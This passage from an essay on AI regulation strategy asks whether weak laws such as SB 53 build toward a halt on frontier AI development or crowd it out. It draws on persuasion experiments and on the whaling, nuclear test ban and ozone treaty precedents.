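Drug regulation shows how such a moment can help people who have prepared. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when news of thalidomide reached the American public in July 1962. Congress passed a stronger version that October. It could act quickly partly because Kefauver's staff had already done much of the work and the FDA already employed people who could enforce a new law. A movement that wins a vote to halt AI will need inspectors and chip records. PauseAI seems to recognise this, since one of its staff helped design the Compute Pause Button.

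### Which system should change?

Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* attacks the data-centre moratorium from the left as "mildly reformist". The article argues that the moratorium would leave the same corporations in charge of AI, that workers would still be fighting them for wages and job security, and that a later government could remove any privacy protections Congress added. It also questions the environmental case for the bill, predicting that AI will produce less than 1 per cent of global greenhouse emissions by 2035. It advocates abolishing the big technology companies and giving workers and communities ownership of technology.

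Gorz might have agreed. A moratorium that ends with union jobs and a share of the profits resembles the subsidised building in his housing example, because the companies keep their position and more people benefit from it.

But who owns an AI laboratory is a separate question from whether its work can be halted. A publicly owned laboratory that trained superintelligence would satisfy much of Truthdig's complaint and still alarm MIRI. MIRI's treaty, in turn, would let current companies keep owning and selling today's models, so a socialist could see it as thoroughly reformist even though it would be the largest change on offer to someone who fears extinction. The moratorium does little to change corporate ownership and somewhat more to change the race for computing power, so whether it is "reformist" depends on which of the two a person wants to change.

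### Who has to prove that a stop should end?

California's ban on new nuclear plants is a useful precedent for a halt with a condition attached. In June 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, which could have restricted existing reactors as well as new ones. Days before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed a milder set of laws, and voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. The radical proposal seems to have helped a more moderate ban become law, contrary to what Leicht expects for AI.

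Under one of those laws, California cannot approve a new nuclear plant until its Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. A disposal site does not have to be open yet. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it within 100 legislative days. The burden therefore falls on people who want to build, and opponents can still object after the commission is satisfied.

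In 1978 the commission found that the condition had not been met, and San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant that year. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a national waste site, but Nevada fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it. California's ban was still in force in 2025, after 49 years, although some legislators had tried to exempt small reactors. The ban lasted partly because the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 and partly because utilities had their own reasons not to build.

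The law exempted plants that were already under construction, and four reactors at those plants opened in the 1980s. Two of them, at Diablo Canyon, supplied almost a tenth of the state's electricity, and in 2022 the legislature voted to keep them open beyond their planned closure. Data centres exempt from a construction freeze could similarly become harder to close, because no one would be allowed to build replacements.

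A legislature can also repeal a condition that no one has met. Wisconsin repealed a similar nuclear ban in 2016, and Kentucky did the same in 2017. The United States still had no permanent site for the waste, but legislators wanted the option of nuclear power. Putting the burden of proof on developers prolongs a halt only while the public accepts the reason for it.

Sanders's pause sets a much easier condition than California did, because the government only has to staff a department and write rules. A stricter version could adopt the condition in a statement quoted in the data-centre bill's findings. In that statement, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others ask for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely. That condition would give developers a reason to pay for safety research during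 the halt. But the law would need to specify what evidence counts and who judges it. Otherwise a few determined doubters could prolong the halt indefinitely, or a president could declare a scientific consensus that didn't exist.

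## Do weak rules lead to strong ones, or take their place?

Most AI rules passed so far are weak by the standards of anyone who wants to be able to halt development. California's SB 53, for example, makes developers publish plans and report incidents but gives no official the power to stop a model. Such a law could lead to stronger ones by training staff, winning allies and making the next law look like a smaller change. Or it could take their place, because voters and politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem and stop pressing for more. Which of these happens largely determines whether the law is what Gorz called a reformist or a non-reformist reform.

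Dickens (2026) argues in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that weak rules can both help and hinder strong ones. He wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. He is glad when weak rules pass, but thinks strong ones are "a lot better". Officials could not enforce a ban without knowing who can build advanced AI, so he sees rules that monitor developers or chips as a necessary step towards one. Incident reports and whistleblowers may also reveal something alarming while governments can still react. But campaigners who spend time on weak rules have less time for strong ones, and legislators can reject strong rules by saying the country already has rules and needs no more.

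Dickens looked for evidence on whether weak rules do more to bring about strong ones or to take their place, and found examples of both. He points out that even where a strong rule followed a weak one, a change in public attitudes may have caused both rules.

He thinks supporters of a ban can safely endorse SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because neither was competing with a stronger bill. That is fair for SB 53, which came a year after the stronger SB 1047 failed, but less so for RAISE, whose final text replaced a stronger version that New York's legislature had already passed.

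### Does asking for less help a bill pass?

The law professor Peter Salib wants people who fear catastrophe to support the AI safety bills on offer. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he is puzzled by writers who agree that AI could cause large disasters and that targeted rules are needed, but oppose each targeted bill when it is proposed.

Some campaigners for a pause, by contrast, see SB 1047 as evidence against asking for moderate rules. Colleagues had told them for years that a pause was politically impossible and that they should ask for something moderate. Those colleagues considered SB 1047 moderate, yet several leading developers fought it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The campaigners argue that if companies resist a moderate bill as hard as they would resist a ban, moderation gains nothing, and it would be better to build a mass movement that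 makes a pause respectable.

One veto is thin evidence for this, and not every developer opposed the bill to the end. After some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, so asking for less did eventually work. But SB 53 lacked the shutdown requirement and the court orders that would have helped with a halt. The companies may care less about how many duties a bill contains than about whether anyone can use it to stop them. If so, campaigners who compromise can win a good deal of disclosure but very little power to halt development.

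SB 53 has also led to demands for stronger rules. After the break-in at Hugging Face, both OpenAI and Newsom wanted to strengthen the law, and it helped that there was already one to amend.

### What the experiments measured

Psychologists have studied a small version of the stepping-stone idea, which salespeople call getting a foot in the door, since the 1960s. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that they had asked Californians to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked those who had agreed whether they would put a large, ugly billboard on their lawn. About 76 per cent said yes, compared with 17 per cent of people asked only about the billboard.

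Later experiments had weaker results. Beaman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 15 years of them in 1983, which Dickens considers the most rigorous relevant research he knows of. He reports that the results were mixed and sometimes the opposite of what was expected. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 between a small first request and later agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed overall, a correlation of that size would mean that roughly 58 per cent agreed after a small first request and 42 per cent without one.

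Asking for too much first and then retreating works about as well, with a correlation of 0.15. But *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis of 35 years of research on the tactic, found that it slightly raised the number of people who said yes and had no reliable effect on what they then did. So psychology gives little support to campaigners who open with a ban in the hope of getting a licence, or with disclosure in the hope of getting a ban.

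The results of these experiments don't transfer well to AI law. In the experiments, one person answers two requests within days or weeks, and nobody argues for refusing. A legislature may vote on its second AI bill years after the first, with different members and lobbyists who have spent those years preparing.

Experiments on rival policies come closer to answering this question. In six experiments published in 2019, three behavioural scientists tested whether offering a mild energy measure lowers support for a carbon tax. The mild measure was a nudge that signs households up for green electricity unless they opt out. In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined that they were policymakers. Among those who could choose only between a tax of $40 a ton and doing nothing, 70 per cent chose the tax. The others could also choose the nudge, either alone or with the tax at no extra cost. Only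 55 per cent of them chose the tax, with or without the nudge.

A larger experiment, with 802 people, tested whether participants simply disliked adopting two policies at once. Support for the tax fell from 45 to 26 per cent when the green nudge was added to the options, but was 44 per cent when the added nudge was about retirement savings. So a nudge reduced support for the tax only when it seemed to address the same problem as the tax.

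Asking about the nudge first reduced support for the carbon tax even among people with policy expertise. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76 per cent backed the tax when the researchers asked about it first, and 59 per cent did when they asked about the nudge first.

In the last experiment, the researchers found two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when the question about it came first and 60 per cent when it came after the nudge. It recovered to 72 per cent if participants learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, and to 73 per cent if they learned that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Support for the nudge barely changed in either case. This suggests that campaigners who want both SB 53 and a power to halt could help their cause by telling people plainly that SB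 53 cannot stop a model.

Promises by companies may have a similar effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House Accord, which most of the leading American developers signed together, looks a lot like that case.

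But the effect on the public nearly vanished when other researchers tested for it again. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 people. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no significant difference to support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. When they repeated the earlier experiment on a whole industry, they found no effect in the full sample, and a drop in support of less than 2 points among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

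Kim and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel out. People who heard about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think someone was already fixing the problem, which made them want regulation less. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought this tended to want regulation more. The studies don't settle whether pledges work better on the officials whom companies lobby directly, and for AI the effect on officials may matter more than public opinion.

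A mild measure can also build support for a strict one if people see the two as a package. *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (Hertie School, 2026) describes a French experiment with more than 2,600 people, in which 49 per cent supported lowering the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h. Support rose to 75 per cent when people heard that ministers would also restrict their own travel. Restricting ministers' travel would hardly reduce emissions, but it made the speed limit seem fairer. A halt to frontier AI development might gain support in the same way if it also applied to the government's own projects.

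These climate policies differ from most AI rules in whom they burden. Drivers and households pay a carbon tax, so they are tempted by a painless alternative. A licensing law for frontier models would mostly cost a few companies money, so voters have less reason to want an alternative. A long halt would burden ordinary people more, because they would wait longer for better products and perhaps for new medicines. Crowding-out is therefore a bigger worry for a halt than for stricter licensing.

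A campaigner deciding whether to accept a weak law can put the question in simple terms. Let *w* be the good the weak law does, as a share of what a strong law would do, and let *d* be the amount by which passing it lowers the chance of the strong law. The weak law is worth having if

*w* > *d*.

If SB 53 does 3 per cent as much good as a power to halt, it is worth passing unless it lowers the chance of getting that power by more than three percentage points. If it raises the chance, it is clearly worth passing. We cannot tell from the experiments how much it would change the chance, because a ten-point fall in public support might ruin a bill or make no difference to it.

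### How climate laws grew stricter

Political scientists who study climate law are more optimistic that weak early policies can lead to stronger ones. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, observe that California and the European Union mostly supported clean technology before they put a price on carbon. The early policies made the technology cheaper and created businesses that wanted more climate policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. A growing clean-energy industry supports stronger policy, which makes the industry grow further.

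Germany is the standard example. From 2000 it guaranteed a fixed price to anyone who supplied renewable power, when solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes how costs then fell and a new industry of manufacturers and investors defended the policy against the big utilities. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20 to 30 per cent, and later set a target of at least 80 per cent for 2050. In California, green businesses helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that threatened the state's climate law.

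The same history shows that early measures such as subsidies can be hard to withdraw once someone depends on them. By 2016, more than 2,100 German companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were at least partially exempt from the charge that paid for renewables. Pahle and colleagues think the exemptions kept heavy industry from attacking the whole scheme, but they also worry about locking in a bad policy. To show that one policy led to another, they say, a researcher has to identify an obstacle, explain how the earlier policy removed it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard in practice.

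Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, note that most of the evidence comes from case studies of this kind. They surveyed Swiss voters just before the June 2021 referendum in which the country narrowly rejected a climate law. Voters who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices. So were people who lived near more charging stations for electric cars, at least when the price applied to transport. But the researchers could not randomly assign people's opinions of past policies or where they lived, and people who like climate policy may simply rate all of it highly.

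The climate sequence worked by building up an industry that gains when the rules tighten. AI regulation is creating some similar businesses, such as auditors, evaluators and makers of monitoring equipment. They would profit from stricter audits, but most would lose their customers in a halt. The main exception is firms that make equipment for tracking and inspecting chips, which governments would still need to buy during a halt. Climate policy is therefore stronger evidence that light AI regulation can grow into heavy regulation than that it can lead to a halt.

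### Whaling, from quotas to zero

In December 1946 the main whaling countries agreed to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, which was meant to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". It set up the International Whaling Commission, which could limit the catch each season. WWF describes the commission as a "whalers club" for its first 15 years, with limits far too high to protect whales. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimates that whalers killed about 703,000 whales in the 1960s.

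The International Whaling Commission grew stricter in steps, though in 1960 a critic could reasonably have called it a textbook case of reform that protects an industry. It banned hunting blue and humpback whales in 1966 and fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere in 1976. In 1979 it banned factory ships for every species except minke whales, and in 1982 it voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season.

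The whaling treaty's rules made the moratorium possible. Any country could join, even if it had never hunted whales, and each had one vote. After a 1972 United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium, countries with no whaling industry joined and voted for one. Changing the catch limits required three-quarters of the votes cast. The moratorium passed 25 to 7, with five abstentions, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it. Because the commission already set catch limits every year, its members could stop the industry by setting them to zero, without writing a new treaty.

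The voting threshold that made the whaling moratorium hard to pass later made it hard to lift. In 2006 the pro-whaling countries won a vote, 33 to 32, to declare the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. But they would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to change the catch limits, so the limits stayed at zero. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reported that members reaffirmed the moratorium in 2024 by 37 to 12.

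The treaty also lets a government exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within a set period, and Norway still hunts whales under its objection. Japan withdrew its own objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights, but kept killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. It left the commission in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. The total that WWF's *31,984 have been killed by whaling since the IWC moratorium* gives for all these hunts is less than half of an average year's catch in the 1960s.

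Much of that drop would have happened anyway. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) notes that whaling was already declining by the 1970s because fewer whales were left to catch, and that some countries had stopped before the ban. The reference publisher EBSCO attributes the moratorium largely to whaling's falling profits. The commission adopted the ban 36 years after its founding treaty, when the industry had little business left to protect.

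### Nuclear tests, from the air to underground

In the 1950s and early 1960s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere scattered radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found some of it in children's teeth. Public alarm helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water. In the preamble, the three governments said they wanted to end all nuclear tests for all time.

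After the partial test ban of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over 1,000 more nuclear tests underground, about two-thirds of all the tests they ever conducted. President Kennedy had won over his military chiefs, whose support he needed to get the ban through the Senate, partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing. He therefore secured the partial ban by committing to the activity that campaigners had wanted to end. The campaigns against testing faded after 1963, though the Vietnam War also drew activists away.

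Countries without nuclear weapons used a clause in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty to call a conference in January 1991 on extending the ban to underground tests. But any amendment needed the consent of all three original members, and the United States and Britain opposed this one. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the three countries had stopped testing, but it has never entered into force.

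The partial ban did a lot of good by greatly reducing fallout. France and China refused to sign, but they too eventually moved their tests underground. The three governments might not have agreed to a full ban in 1963 even if the partial one had not been available, since they had been negotiating over one for years and disagreed about how many inspections it would need. But by removing the harm that voters could see, the treaty also removed much of their reason to keep asking for a full ban.

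### Ozone, from half to nothing

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Events after the first rules supported the crowding-out view. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped its research into substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

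The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 also began with partial cuts. Its members agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs, then cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. In June 1990 they agreed to phase these chemicals out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to January 1996. Poorer countries got more time, as well as money from a common fund.

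Several features of the treaty helped. Its members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. They could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. Such a decision bound every member without ratification, including those that had voted against it. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

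New science mattered at least as much. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in March 1988 a panel of scientists confirmed that human-made chemicals were damaging the layer. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It could afford to because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements. Governments might also have tightened a weaker treaty under this pressure, but probably not so quickly.

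### What separates the cases

| | Whaling | Nuclear tests | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | Catch limits | No tests in air, space or water | Cut of 50 per cent |
| Could members set the limit to zero? | Yes | No, the rule limited places and not numbers | Yes |
| Built-in review | Regular meetings to set limits | None | At least every four years |
| Who could tighten it | Three-quarters of votes, with exemptions for objectors | A majority that included all three founders | Two-thirds, binding on everyone |
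| Alternative to the banned activity | Other oils and foods | Testing underground | Other chemicals |
| Time from first treaty to an agreed stop | 36 years | 33 years, and still not in force | Under 3 years |

Three cases cannot show which feature matters most, and all of these features may matter less than how profitable the activity was. But the alternatives available to the regulated industry deserve particular attention. Refrigerator makers could give up the activity the rule was meant to end by switching to a chemical that did little harm to the ozone layer, and they did, whereas weapons designers could move their tests underground and go on improving their weapons.

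### Which AI rules could tighten?

Most of the numbers in AI laws could not be used to halt frontier development. If California lowered SB 53's compute threshold to zero, every developer would have to publish something, but all of them could keep training. The whaling commission's number was different because it capped whaling itself. The closest American equivalent is the SAFE draft's bounds on growth in capabilities. A cap on training compute, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, would also work this way, as would operating licences for chips that officials can renew for less computation each time.

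Built-in reviews are more common but usually weak. California's review produces only recommendations to the legislature. The European Commission's review can change which models face extra duties, but not how large those models may be. FRONTIER's July text would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

Outsiders have the least power to strengthen the rules, since the six companies that signed the White House Accord can change it among themselves. At the whaling commission, the decisive votes came from countries that had no fleets to protect. The nearest American counterpart is a state whose economy depends little on AI companies, but a federal law that overrode the states would work rather like the founders' veto over changes to the test-ban treaty. Most countries have no frontier developer to protect, but if an international agreement required both American and Chinese consent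 to every change, either country could block stronger rules.

Open membership carries the risk that countries will join to support one side. WWF notes that some countries with no whaling industry joined the whaling commission to support the whalers. If an AI treaty gave every country a vote, the United States or China could recruit friendly governments, so the treaty would need a high threshold for relaxing the limits as well as for tightening them.

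If frontier development were halted, people who use AI would still have a substitute, because MIRI's proposals would keep narrow systems legal and Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave today's models available. Frontier developers would have no substitute, and they are in a much worse position than DuPont was, because CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas better models are nearly the whole of Anthropic's plan. Developers will therefore probably fight each step in a sequence of rules harder than the chemical companies did.

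A law that blocked only releases, or capped only compute, would leave developers a way to keep advancing, just as the 1963 test ban let countries keep testing nuclear weapons underground. A ban on releases could also weaken the pressure for a halt over time. Voters would no longer encounter alarming new models, much as they no longer encountered fallout after 1963, and they might stop asking what the companies were building.

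Voters would no longer see alarming new models, much as they no longer saw reports of fallout after the 1963 test ban, and they might stop asking what the companies were building.

### Is there time for a sequence?

Even the Montreal Protocol, the quickest of these examples, took 33 months to get from partial cuts to an agreed phase-out. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would grow by a factor of

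9^(33/12) ≈ 420

in that time. Over the four years that the protocol allows between reviews, it would grow more than 6,500-fold. A limit that seemed strict at one review would have lost most of its meaning by the next.

A second step that looks easy today may also be much harder in two years, because AI companies gain revenue, customers and political allies between one law and the next. CFC makers, by contrast, had less to lose with each step because they were already selling substitutes.

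Legislators could partly address this by putting the whole sequence into one law. The original Montreal Protocol did this on a small scale, scheduling a freeze and then two cuts. An AI law could set a compute limit that falls every six months unless Congress votes to keep it where it is, or a growth limit that drops to zero if a model passes a specified test of automated research. Supporters would then have to win only one vote, and opponents would have to win a later one to stop the limits from tightening. The companies would understand this, and such a bill would be harder to pass than SB 53 was.

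The value of a weak rule depends a good deal on when dangerous AI is likely to arrive. Someone who expects it in 20 years can start with disclosure rules, let an agency gain experience, and seek stronger rules later, but someone who expects it in two years should care mainly about whether the first law contains a limit that an official can lower quickly. An opponent of a halt might accept audits and reports and lobby only against that limit.
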